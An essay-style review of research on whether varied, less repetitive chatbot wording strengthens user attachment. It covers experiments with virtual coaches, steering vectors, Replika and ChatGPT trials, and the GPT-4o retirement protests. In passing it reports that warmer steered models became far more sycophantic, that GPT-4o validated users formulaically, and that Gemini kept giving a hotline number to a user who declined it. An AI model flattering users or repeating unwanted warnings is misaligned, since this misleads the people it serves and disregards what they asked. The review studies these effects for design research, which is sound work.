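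Bickmore's group offered three explanations for the walking result. Hearing the same words every day might help people form a habit, more frequent coaching might work less well, or people might take an entertaining coach less seriously. A companion experiment with 26 people is some evidence against the habit explanation. Karen told the same stories as either her own or a friend's, changing little more than the pronouns. People talked to her more when the stories were her own, but they again walked less, even though neither version was more repetitive.

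If repetition protects users, people should return more often to a varied agent. But they should also return more often if the varied Karen was just less boring, which is a much simpler explanation. One participant with the fixed version wrote that Karen was "getting very repetitive" and described wanting to click through the answers quickly to avoid listening. The participant was complaining about tedium, and nothing in the comment suggests that the repetition had reminded them they were talking to a machine.

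The experiment also changed wording, topic order and pictures together, so we can't tell which of them brought people back. It had few participants, who were mostly well educated and were paid for each conversation. They talked to a cartoon character about their step counts, not about personal problems such as a quarrel. Most importantly, the researchers never asked whether people missed Karen when she was unavailable or saw less of their friends.

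### A daily questionnaire in new words

Bickmore also worked on the closest test so far of wording from a language model. Yun, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues (2023), in *Keeping Users Engaged During Repeated Interviews by a Virtual Agent*, asked 105 people in the United States to talk once a day for two weeks with Marie, an animated interviewer. Marie asked eight questions about symptoms of depression, and they chose their answers from a menu.

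One group of 35 heard the standard questions every day. For the second group, the software chose at random from 67 rewordings, which ChatGPT and GPT-3 had written and a psychologist had checked. The third group heard the reworded questions along with jokes, anecdotes and sympathetic remarks, which language models had also written. The table gives averages for the first three measures and medians for the others.

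| Measure | Standard questions | Reworded questions | Reworded questions and small talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, out of 14 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 10.8 |
| Share completing at least seven | 80% | 97% | 89% |
| Repetitiveness, rated daily (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Liking for Marie (1 to 5) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Naturalness of the conversation (1 to 5) | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Relationship, from stranger (1) to close friend (5) | 2.5 | 3 | 2 |

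None of these differences is statistically significant. The last row comes closest to measuring a bond, and there one of the two groups with reworded questions scored higher than the group with standard questions, while the other scored lower.

But the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. People who heard the reworded questions had an average of 1.4 more conversations than those who heard the standard ones, and the data are compatible with anything from slightly fewer conversations to three more. In the experiments by Kleinert and colleagues, labelling a partner as an AI reduced closeness by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If repeated wording had an effect of that size, a comparison of two groups of 35 would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting it. Researchers would need about 250 people in each group for a four-in-five chance.

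Rewording the questions also did little to make Marie seem less repetitive. Participants' daily ratings of her repetitiveness hardly differed between the groups, although those who heard the standard questions mentioned repetition more often in their written comments. One participant in the second group complained that Marie's feedback was repetitive, and people in all the groups said the same of the answer menus. If a developer varies only one part of a conversation, users may still notice the parts that stay the same.

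Some of the rewordings also changed what the questions asked or implied. A standard question asked how often the person had felt depressed in the past seven days, and one of its replacements asked about changes in sleep. Others began with "Since we last spoke", which implies that Marie remembers the user. If people in the second group had felt closer to Marie, the suggestion of a shared history might have been the reason.

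The results are also harder to interpret because participants had to complete at least seven conversations to be paid. That requirement probably kept some bored people talking, which would hide part of any effect on use.

### New words or a relevant answer

An agent that responds to what people tell it will usually also vary its wording, because people tell it different things. Several experiments have therefore changed the agent's responsiveness and the variety of its wording at the same time.

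In *Facilitating Natural Conversational Agent Interactions* (Schuetzler, Grimes and colleagues, 2014), students described 12 pictures to a chat partner. They were told the partner might be a computer or a person, but it was always a computer. One version of the bot asked the same three questions about every picture. The other also followed each question with one that depended on the student's answer. For example, when a student called a scene enjoyable, the bot asked what about the image made them happy.

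The analysis covered 55 students. Of the 24 who had the fixed bot, 79% said their partner was definitely a computer, compared with 42% of the 31 who had the adaptive bot. Although the adaptive bot mostly searched for keywords, students found it much more engaging, rating it 5.0 out of 7 against 3.7 for the fixed bot, a difference of more than one standard deviation.

The students' typing also suggests that they treated the adaptive bot more like a person. They had to lie about three of the pictures. With the fixed bot, they took about 26% longer to start answering when they lied than when they told the truth, compared with only about 1% longer with the adaptive bot. Schuetzler and colleagues suggest that people try to keep up a normal pace with a partner who seems engaged, as they would when lying to a friend.

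The adaptive bot was more varied than the fixed one, but it also responded to what students wrote and asked about twice as many questions. Variety is probably not the main reason for its success, because both bots repeated the three main questions for all 12 pictures. Despite this repetition, many students still doubted that their partner was a computer.

A later experiment, reported in *An Investigation of Conversational Agent Relevance, Presence, and Engagement* (Schuetzler, Grimes and Giboney, 2018), compared a bot whose replies fitted the conversation with one whose replies did not. People found the bot with relevant replies more humanlike and felt more strongly that someone was there with them, and this made the bot more engaging.

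In a series of studies with 450 participants, published in 2020, Schuetzler and Grimes tried to separate how tailored a chatbot's replies are from how varied they are. They had assumed at first that tailored replies would always be varied too. A reviewer disagreed, so they added a fourth condition to their second study to explore replies that were tailored but not varied. Such a bot might answer one message with "You mentioned your sister. How did that make you feel?" and the next with "You mentioned your job. How did that make you feel?" Across the series, people perceived bots with more conversational skill as more humanlike. But conversational skill here includes both tailoring and variety, so the overall result can't be attributed to variety alone.

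*Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions* (2023) describes another experiment, which varied how a chatbot referred to what people had told it the week before. It either quoted their words exactly, paraphrased them or did not mention them. The 161 people whose ratings were analysed found the chatbot more engaging when it quoted or paraphrased them. Paraphrasing scored slightly higher than quoting, but the difference could be due to chance. The experiment tested how the chatbot repeated users' words, not how it varied its own stock phrases, so it only suggests that remembering something matters more than how the chatbot words the memory.

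These results support the idea that stock replies put people off mainly when they ignore what the user has said. The woman who confides in a chatbot every night might forgive a repeated opening line if the rest of the reply was about her sister. If so, removing that line would change her bond with the chatbot much less than making the replies more specific to her.

### Irregularities that do not make an agent seem human

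Even if regularity makes a chatbot seem mechanical, some irregularities, such as typing errors, can make it seem less human. In *I Believe in a Thing Called Bot* (Westerman, Cross and Lindmark, 2018), people put prepared questions to a "chatbot" that a researcher was secretly operating. Some of its replies contained typing errors or words in capitals, and the errors made it seem less human. The inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study likewise wrongly took mistakes as a sign of a machine. The effect of an irregularity therefore depends on what users think machines are like, which may change as they get to know newer chatbots.

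Variety can also reveal that a program is choosing its words at random. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) suggested that people might see a model as less human if they saw several of its answers to the same question. They gave each of 19 current and former students at their university one of four questions, such as who invented the light bulb. Each student read a single answer from GPT-4 and, separately, two sets of ten answers, one with colours showing what the answers had in common. The students then rated how human the model seemed and how much they trusted it.

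The ratings did not differ significantly, but with only 19 people, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. The students' comments varied. One said the similarity of the ten answers made the model seem reliable, while another thought the differences between them showed how much it knew. All the answers came from the same temperature setting, so the experiment tested the effect of seeing more answers, not of making them more random.

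The idea behind it still matters for companion chatbots. Suppose a chatbot tells a user to forgive her sister, and when she asks for another version of the reply, it tells her to keep her distance. The second reply may be just as well written, but she can now tell that neither was a considered opinion, which she would not have learned if the chatbot had given the same advice twice. More varied ideas could therefore signal to users that the chatbot is artificial, a possibility the five-link hypothesis does not allow for.

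Irregular behaviour in people seems to have a different effect. In *How does Variability Affect Humanization?*, Wald and Risen showed observers graphs of a person's behaviour over time on a trait such as friendliness. Observers thought a person whose behaviour went up and down was more capable of feeling, but less capable of thinking and reasoning, than someone who behaved consistently.

This partly resolves the doubt, based on Waytz and Young's experiments, that unpredictability might make people notice a mind that plans rather than one that feels. Wald and Risen also gave some observers false feedback about how well they had predicted the person, to separate the effects of variability and uncertainty. Variability did more than uncertainty to make the person seem capable of feeling, but the results for thinking were mixed.

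However, the finding is about character, not phrasing, and the observers were judging people, whom they already knew to have feelings. If the result carries over to chatbots, an unstable personality would be more of a concern than varied phrasing.

### Evidence from current kinds of chatbot

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given some users a modern chatbot with stock phrases and others the same chatbot without them, then measured attachment. Nor does anyone seem to have compared temperature settings this way. The evidence on modern chatbots is mostly correlational, and the results are mixed.

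*MATE* (2025) provides the clearest support for the hypothesis. In its two studies, people talked with GPT-4o in several stages. Participants in the first study complained that it validated them in the same way whatever they shared, which they noticed only after several exchanges. Some also found its formal tone and repeated structures mechanical, and one said "everything felt so formal and formulaic". Gueorguieva and colleagues later described a template in models' sympathetic replies, which they also expect users to overlook at first and notice after repeated use.

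Participants in *MATE* felt closer to GPT-4o at each stage despite these complaints. Their closeness grew more when its stock transitions became less frequent from one stage to the next, as one would expect if repetition held closeness back. The correlation was −0.39, which means that changes in the frequency of transitions account statistically for about 15% of the differences in how much closeness grew.

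This is also what we would expect if closeness reduced repetition. Someone who is warming to a chatbot may write longer and more personal messages, which give the model more to respond to, so it uses fewer stock phrases. Replies with fewer stock transitions may also have been better in other ways. Closeness rose despite the repetition, so the repetition at most slowed the increase.

Data from a role-play service suggest the opposite. In *Unveiling the Secrets of Engaging Conversations*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared 53 pairs of models on a platform where users chat with fictional characters. In each pair, one model had kept more of its users than the other on at least six days out of seven. The researchers then examined 1,000 conversations from each model, looking for features that distinguished the models that kept more users.

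Varied vocabulary made no significant difference, but models whose consecutive replies were often nearly identical in meaning kept more of their users, a result the researchers had not expected. *Unveiling the Impact of Multi-Modal Interactions on User Engagement* (2024) also reports that slight repetition between consecutive replies was associated with longer conversations and more returning users.

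These findings are weaker evidence for repetition than they seem. The vocabulary measure covered only word sequences repeated within a single reply, so a chatbot could open every reply with the same sentence and still get a perfect score. Much of the repetition in meaning came from descriptions of the scene and the characters' actions, while the characters' dialogue kept changing. Readers want some repetition of this kind, such as when two characters are still sitting by the same fire. The models also differed in their underlying software and training, and the more successful ones wrote longer replies, which may have left more room for descriptions of scene and action.

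In the role-play data, models that kept to a character's personality retained more users, which fits the parasocial prediction that people return to a familiar manner. The researchers counted catchphrases as part of that personality, along with hobbies and values. A repeated phrase can therefore belong to a character users like, and a developer who removed every repeated phrase from such a chatbot might make it less attractive.

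However, most of these conversations were short. Users sent an average of 11 messages in the sampled conversations, although a few exchanged thousands within days. The average results therefore mostly describe people trying out a character. Someone who has talked to the same character for months may respond to its habits quite differently.

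## Trials of humanlike and relationship-seeking chatbots

Researchers have tested warm and humanlike chatbots in larger trials than they have tested varied wording, and several of these larger trials measured people's bonds with the chatbot. The results bear on the last two links of the hypothesis, which run from seeing a chatbot as less like a person to having a weaker bond with it. None of these trials changed wording variety alone. One made replies less regular but also changed several other things. The others compared different degrees of warmth, voices or topics, or compared using a chatbot with not using one.

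### How a steering vector changes a chatbot's manner

Kirk and colleagues used versions of one chatbot that differed in how hard they tried to form a relationship with users. The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences, and disclosed more about themselves over time. The relationship-avoiding versions were formal and impersonal.

A written instruction can produce this difference, but a participant might undo it by asking the chatbot to talk like a close friend. When the researchers simulated such requests, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. With the researchers' own method, a steering vector, the shift was less than a quarter of a point.

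A language model processes text in layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which it passes to the next layer. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which the software adds to the activations at one layer. Suppose a token had only three activations, 0.2, −1.0 and 0.5, and the vector was 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1. Adding half the vector gives 0.4, −0.9 and 0.45, while subtracting all of it gives −0.2, −1.2 and 0.6. The later layers work from the changed numbers, so the model favours different words without being retrained.

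Kirk and colleagues found their vector in four steps:

1. They had three language models write thousands of test cases, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one, and discarded the poorer cases.
2. They added a trial vector to the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, and measured how this changed the probability of each reply.
3. They adjusted the vector to make the relationship-seeking reply more likely and the other less likely. About half the time they subtracted the vector and trained for the opposite result, so that it would work in both directions.
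4. They repeated this at different layers and chose a vector for layer 31, which changed the model's manner strongly and its coherence very little.

The third step increases this quantity, in which "warm" and "cold" stand for the probabilities of the two replies:

log(warm after ÷ warm before) − log(cold after ÷ cold before)

If the vector doubled the probability of the warm reply and halved that of the cold one, its score would be log 2 − log ½, or about 1.39. A vector that doubled both probabilities would score zero, because the ratio between them would not change.

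The researchers could then set the strength of the effect with a multiplier, λ. A λ of 0 leaves the model's behavior unchanged, 1 adds the whole vector, and −1 subtracts it. In a preliminary study with 297 people, higher values of λ made the chatbot seem steadily more relationship-seeking.

The vector targeted warmth and humanlike claims, not variety of wording. It could have increased or decreased variety, since a warmer model might respond more freely or might repeat stock endearments. The vector also affected sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Scores on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than in the main trials. People who became attached to the warmer versions may therefore have been responding partly to being agreed with.

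### Liking a chatbot less and missing it more

The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ, to emotional topics or debates about government policy, and to a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

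The trials used a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less.

The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones in the four-week trial. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

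| Measure | Average difference | What happened over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The gap shrank |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | The gap stayed about the same |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
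| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | Little change after the first week |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for answers at the start |

The gap in how engaging people found the chatbots closed because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19. Repetition may have contributed to the fall, if jokes and expressions of sympathy that charmed people in the first week had become familiar by the fourth. The trial cannot test this explanation. If it is right, familiarity made the chatbot less enjoyable without stopping people from growing sadder at the end of the week, which would suggest that repetition does not strongly protect against unhealthy attachment.

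The rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose both daily access to the chatbot and a paid daily task. Losing the task might explain some of the general increase, but it cannot easily explain why sadness was greater with the relationship-seeking versions, because the study ended the same way for every group.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for attachment in participants' behaviour. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Those who said goodbye reported much more sadness about conversations ending than those who didn't (65.6 against 35.9). But on average, people were no more likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions than to the relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many said goodbye to the coldest version. Nearly 16% of the people who said goodbye to that version felt worse afterwards,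 compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Saying goodbye can therefore be a courtesy as well as a sign of attachment.

The researchers sorted participants by whether their wanting and liking of the chatbot had each risen or fallen, and found that 23% wanted it more while liking it less. About four more people in every hundred showed this pattern with a relationship-seeking version than with a relationship-avoiding one. The increase was about nine in every hundred when the comparison combined a relationship-seeking chatbot with emotional topics.

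The method categorized everyone by the direction of change, so the 23% would include a person whose sadness rose slightly and whose liking fell slightly. It is therefore not the share of people who developed an unhealthy attachment. Relationship-seeking versions also had no detectable effect on either of the trial's two measures of health, one covering mood and general wellbeing and the other loneliness and social connection. Participants felt a little better right after talking to these versions, but the boost shrank over the month.

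The lack of lasting benefit matters because people might reasonably miss something that was good for them. In a more recent trial by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues, texting a random stranger every day reduced loneliness over time, but talking to a highly supportive chatbot did not (Petrova, 2026, *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*).

The four-week trial gives some support to the later steps in the hypothesis. People were sadder to leave the versions that they saw more as a friend and whose manner made AI seem more conscious to them. But the vector changed all of these responses together. A person might miss a warm chatbot because it seemed human, or because it was kind and agreed with her. In the second case, a stock phrase that reminded her it was a machine would do little to weaken the bond.

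Giving the chatbot a memory made almost no difference to the main measures of attachment, although participants clearly noticed it and saw a chatbot with memory slightly more as a friend. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points higher for seeming to remember them. A warm manner can apparently create some of the impression of a shared history.

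### What the curve means for a more natural chatbot

The version at λ = 0.5 scored highest for engagement, attachment, being seen as a friend and making people want AI companionship in future. People liked the more relationship-seeking version at λ = 1 less and were less attached to it.

Incoherence is unlikely to explain the fall for the strongest version, which still wrote clearly. Kirk and colleagues compare the fall to the uncanny valley and suggest that extreme displays of emotion and claims of lived experience went beyond what people accept from a machine. People might also have found the chatbot pushy, as they would a new acquaintance who became intimate too quickly.

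The researchers had GPT-4.1 rate the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 to see where ordinary chatbots fall on the curve. The median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their own chatbot at λ = 0.28. This is below the peak, so making such a model somewhat warmer would be expected to increase attachment. A developer who saw that users disliked an extremely humanlike chatbot could wrongly conclude that a small step in that direction was safe.

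The true peak could be some way above or below 0.5, because only two of the five versions were warmer than the normal model. It might also differ for a more capable model than Llama 3.1. Ratings of relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on the ten-point scale from 2023 to 2025. If the rise continued, typical models in late 2026 may be close to the peak or past it, in which case extra warmth would reduce attachment.

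The curve's implications also depend on what a developer means by "more natural". If it means more humour, emotion and talk about itself, the change moves the model along the curve. If the model only says equally warm things in more varied words, λ stays the same and the curve can't be used to predict the effect. Removing stock phrases could even make a model less relationship-seeking, because many of them express sympathy. For example, when OpenAI dropped "you're not broken" from ChatGPT's replies, it removed both a repeated phrase and a display of care.

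### A human name, a casual tone and uneven replies

One experiment made a chatbot's replies less regular, though only as part of a larger change. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) first asked 1,100 people in ten countries what had made a chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and 22% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

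The researchers then used these answers to design four versions of GPT-4o, and assigned each of 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States to one of them. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, and they chatted for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food.

The versions differed in two factors. The first, design characteristics, covered the chatbot's presentation and delivery. In the humanlike setting, the chatbot had a human emoji and a name such as Alex, wrote informally with emojis, and varied the length and speed of its replies. In the machinelike setting, it had a robot emoji and its replies were quick, consistent and neutral. The second factor, conversational sociability, covered warmth, empathy, friendly follow-up questions and adapting to the user's style. In the less sociable setting, the chatbot kept to facts and tasks.

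The table shows how much each version raised ratings of "humanlike" (on a scale from 1 to 5) compared with the version that was low on both factors.

| | Factual and task-oriented | Warm and sociable |
|---|---|---|
| **Machinelike design** | 0 (comparison) | +0.181 |
| **Humanlike design** | +0.204 | +0.386 |

The two effects, 0.204 and 0.181 points, add up to 0.385. Ratings on the same scale in the earlier study had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so the combined effect is roughly a third of a standard deviation. That is modest, given that the chatbot's name, tone, timing, length and warmth had all changed at once.

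The irregular length and speed may account for some of the 0.204, but so may the name or the emojis, and one of these features could have offset the effect of another. The instructions also varied the form of the replies without asking for fewer repeated phrases or a wider range of ideas, although the informal style would have changed the vocabulary.

Participants did not trust the chatbot more overall when it seemed more human. They received 100 points, worth real money, and decided how many to give the AI. The AI received three times that number and could return any number of them. Participants gave almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions, and the study was large enough to rule out a difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation.

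People sent more messages to the most humanlike version, by a quarter of a standard deviation. That version also wrote more, which may have encouraged them to reply. As with Bickmore's exercise coach, extra conversation is not evidence of a stronger bond, and four minutes is too short for a bond to form.

The results also differed between countries. The most humanlike version seemed significantly more human to users in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. Brazilians who used humanlike versions were more inclined to use the chatbot again, to trust it and to think it would make a good friend. In Japan, people who used the humanlike design without the added warmth gave lower ratings on all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may more readily notice when a humanlike machine seems inauthentic because they are more familiar with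 such machines.

These national differences need confirmation. Each version had only about 100 users per country, enough to detect only fairly large effects. The researchers compared three versions with the least humanlike one on six outcomes in six countries, 108 comparisons in all. Even if humanlike design had no effect anywhere, about five of these would look significant by chance at the usual threshold. The differences are still a reason not to assume a change that makes Americans feel closer to a chatbot will do the same everywhere.

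### Voice, topic and time spent talking

Voice can make a chatbot seem human without making its sentences less repetitive. In the 28-day trial by Fang and colleagues, which found the low dependence scores mentioned earlier, 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or conversations about anything they liked. OpenAI, which took part in the trial, separately analysed how people used ChatGPT in ordinary life.

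At first, people who used either voice appeared less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, although one might expect a more humanlike chatbot to increase dependence. The advantage shrank among people who talked for longer, especially with the neutral voice. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so the comparison at high levels of use is not fully randomized, and the people who talked longest by voice may have differed from those who typed the most.

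In the ChatGPT trial, personal topics left people slightly lonelier than open-ended conversation did, but also tended to make them less dependent. The British trial seems to conflict with this, but it used a different comparison and a different measure. People assigned to emotional topics in that trial relied on the chatbot more than people assigned to argue about policy, by 8.6 points out of 100. Arguing about policy gives people little reason to bring their problems to the chatbot between sessions, and wanting to do so was part of the measure of reliance. The open-ended conversations in the ChatGPT trial included whatever people would have chosen to discuss, and that trial measured dependence as distress and felt need.

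In the ChatGPT trial, heavier daily use was correlated with greater dependence, loneliness and problematic use, and with less socialising, at the end of the month. Heavy use may cause some of this, but people who are already lonely also have more reason and more time to talk. The trial randomly assigned participants to a voice or a topic but not to heavy or light use, so it cannot show whether heavy use caused these outcomes.

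*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* adds that these associations were small and that the trial had no group without a chatbot. Changes in every group over the month, such as a slight fall in loneliness, might have happened anyway.

### What happens when people start using a companion

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study* assigned 183 people either to text with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Comparing the two groups can show the effect of using the chatbot as a whole, but not which feature caused it. Replika had a name, a personality, a memory and its own habits of speech, so its varied or repetitive wording was only a small part of the difference between the two activities.

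By the end, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought their daily task affected their relationships. Four weeks later, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it after the trial, compared with 62% of the word-game players. Most people given the chatbot evidently did not find it hard to stop. But they were volunteers given an app to try, and the few who kept using it might be the ones at risk of unhealthy attachment.

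In the Replika group, users who saw more human qualities in the chatbot also said it had affected their relationships with other people more (correlation 0.52). They mostly described the effect as helpful, and their scores on a separate scale of social health were no different from other users'.

The researchers proposed that people who want company see the chatbot as more human, and that this makes it affect their social lives more. They used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the association between wanting company and reported social impact was explained by seeing the chatbot as human (anthropomorphism). Each additional point of desire for company was associated with 0.54 points more anthropomorphism, and each point of anthropomorphism was associated with 0.30 points more reported impact. The product, 0.16, is over half of the total association of 0.29.

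The multiplication gives a valid causal estimate only if the causes run in the assumed order. The researchers randomly assigned people to use Replika, but they did not randomize how human it seemed to them. Users who felt that Replika was helping them might have come to see it as more human as a result, and a model with cause and effect reversed would fit the data equally well. Some people may also give high ratings to everything. There is a hint of this in the other group, where players who attributed more human qualities to the word games also reported a greater effect on their relationships (a correlation of 0.33), even though seeing a word game as human is unlikely to affect relationships.

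To test whether anthropomorphism causes the effect, researchers would have to change how human the same companion seems while keeping it equally useful and kind.

In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to use a general-purpose chatbot (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi) for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others used technology as usual. Ratings of attachment rose by 61% in the first group and 28% in the second. The estimated difference between the groups on a scale of problematic dependence was close to zero, but the data were compatible with a difference of about ten percentage points in either direction.

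Attachment and dependence therefore need not change together, at least over five weeks. The rise in attachment may partly reflect the task, because one of the five suggested activities was trying to build a friendship or a deep emotional relationship with the chatbot. The percentages also make the change look larger than it was, since most people began with low ratings. By the end, 36 of the 89 agreed that they felt attached.

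Some participants' explanations relate more closely to the five-link hypothesis than anything in the larger trials. Of the 45 people whose attachment had risen, 21 denied forming an emotional attachment. They said the chatbot's unnatural style, its limited emotional intelligence and the lack of shared experiences had held them back. Repetition may have been part of that style. One Gemini user complained of "generic answers" about their depression and of repeatedly receiving a suicide hotline number after saying they didn't need it.

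These comments suggest that an artificial manner can limit a bond, but people are sometimes wrong about why they feel as they do. The same 21 people had become more attached despite the style they described. The repeated reply also left the Gemini user frustrated and feeling worse, which is a poor way to prevent dependence in someone who has come for help.

### Making the wording less humanlike

If seeming human strengthens unhealthy bonds, developers could make chatbots' language less humanlike without keeping it repetitive. In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) developed ways to measure humanlike language and train a model to use less of it.

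Their measure, HumT, uses an older language model, GPT-2, to estimate how likely a text is after the words "He said" or "She said" and how likely it is after "It said":

HumT = log(probability after a person ÷ probability after a thing)

HumT scores the tone of a single text. "Hello!" gets a positive score because people say it more often than things do, and computer code gets a negative one. A text that is 8% more likely when the speaker is a person than when it is a thing scores about 0.08. HumT does not measure variety, so a chatbot could keep a high score while giving the same warm reply every night, or keep a low score while giving a different dry reply every night.

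Across several large collections of answers, the ones people preferred were slightly less humanlike in tone than the ones they rejected, by about 4% at most. Greetings were an exception, with a small, non-significant difference in the other direction. Humanlike answers also tended to score high for social closeness, with a correlation of 0.87. But GPT-2 produced both scores, and it measured closeness in a similar way, by comparing phrases such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". The correlation therefore shows that the two kinds of language overlap, but not that readers felt close to the chatbot.

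The researchers used DPO to make a small Llama model sound less humanlike, training it on 500 pairs of answers chosen because people preferred the less humanlike one. The resulting model, DumT, sounded less humanlike than the original and scored better overall on a standard benchmark. A model trained on 500 randomly chosen pairs scored about as well, so the improvement probably came from the extra training and not from the plainer tone. The plainer tone did not reduce the overall score, which matters for developers.

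DumT lost points on the benchmark's conversation section because it goes straight to the point, while the answers marked as correct often include pleasantries such as "Sure, I can help with that!" In a comparison on 500 prompts, people chose DumT's answer 40% of the time and the original model's 36% of the time, not a significant difference. Those who preferred DumT found it more concise and informative, and some disliked a machine that pretended to care. Those who preferred the original called it friendly and engaging.

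Many of the phrases that DumT avoids are both humanlike and repetitive. "Happy to help" sounds human at first but mechanical after many repetitions. Removing it makes the chatbot's replies both less predictable and less humanlike, contrary to the assumption in the five-link hypothesis that less repetition makes a chatbot seem more human. The effect depends on what replaces the phrase. If the model goes straight to the answer, its tone becomes plainer, but if it expresses delight in new words every time, it may seem more like a person than before.

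DPO can also narrow the range of a model's responses, as it did in the Olmo 3 models. Cheng and colleagues tested tone and usefulness but not variety, so a developer who wanted a plain but varied chatbot would have to check for both.

Nobody has yet shown that this kind of training prevents unhealthy attachment. Most answers in the comparison responded to ordinary requests, and Cheng and colleagues note that people prefer more empathetic language when they want emotional support. When Chandra and colleagues asked participants how designers should reduce dependence, most wanted clearer statements of what AI cannot do. They advised against focusing on a less engaging tone or on stopping chatbots from saying "I".

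This resistance may be weaker than first reactions suggest. In the British trial, people enjoyed the relationship-avoiding versions more as the weeks passed and found them as helpful as the warm ones. Preference tuning usually relies on ratings of single answers or short conversations, so it would miss that change and favour the warmer chatbot.

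## What long-term users do when a chatbot repeats itself or changes

Two studies that followed people over several weeks seem to support the hypothesis that making chatbots less predictable raises the risk of unhealthy attachment. In one, people did not befriend a chatbot that had become predictable, and in the other, they grew closer to a chatbot that could do many different things. Most of the other evidence comes from posts by people whose chatbot had suddenly changed, and it suggests many were attached to a familiar character.

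### Mitsuku and Replika

Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis of Tilburg University asked 118 people to talk to the chatbot Mitsuku seven times over three weeks. Mitsuku had won a prize for the world's best social chatbot four times. After each conversation, participants rated such things as intimacy, empathy and how much they had disclosed. Their ratings fell over the three weeks, and feelings of friendship stayed low. Croes and Antheunis described a novelty effect, in which the first meeting was fun but Mitsuku then became predictable and people enjoyed talking to it less.

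The five-link hypothesis predicts this result, but so does the simpler explanation that Mitsuku was bad at conversation. In van Zundert's *Interview on chatbots* (2019), the researchers said that participants noticed Mitsuku repeating itself, and that it barely remembered earlier chats, gave some incomprehensible or inappropriate replies, and seemed to lack humour and empathy. A chatbot with those other faults would be disappointing company even if it never repeated itself. Everyone talked to the same Mitsuku, so the study can't show whether more participants would have befriended a less repetitive version.

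Mitsuku often repeated that it was a robot, and the researchers thought this hindered friendship by constantly reminding people that they were talking to a machine. This fits the hypothesis closely, but nobody tested a version without the reminders. The reminders are also a much more direct sign of artificiality than a stock opening such as "That sounds hard", which a person might use too.

The participants were mostly students, and they talked to Mitsuku because a study had asked them to. Losing interest had few consequences for them, whereas a lonely person might keep talking to a predictable chatbot because they have no one else. The British trial by Kirk and colleagues also showed that people can enjoy a chatbot less without their bond with it weakening.

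*A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* (2022) reports interviews with 25 Replika users over 12 weeks. Their relationships with the chatbot formed gradually, and they seemed to grow closer to it because it could take part in a variety of interactions and supported deeper needs, such as social contact and self-reflection.

"Variety of interactions" refers to the range of things Replika could do with a user. This is closer to variety of ideas than variety of wording, and it is also a kind of competence. Someone who can joke with a chatbot in the morning and talk through a worry at night has more reasons to return, even if the chatbot begins every reply the same way. The same study found that unpredictable events and technical problems could hinder or end a relationship. These users apparently wanted a companion that could do many things and behaved reliably.

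The interviews had no comparison group with a more limited Replika, so they show what users thought had brought them closer to it, and users may be wrong. A bond also doesn't depend on constant novelty once it has formed. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) cite research in which people could continue to value their relationship with Replika even when they talked to it less often.

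### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, but after users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, the company brought it back as an option within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

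GPT-4o had very recognisable habits, such as naming people Emily and Sarah in its articles and the unvarying validation that participants in *MATE* complained about. Some users still mourned it, and their protests show that repetition did not prevent strong bonds in everyone. The protests can't show how many more people would have become attached to a less repetitive GPT-4o.

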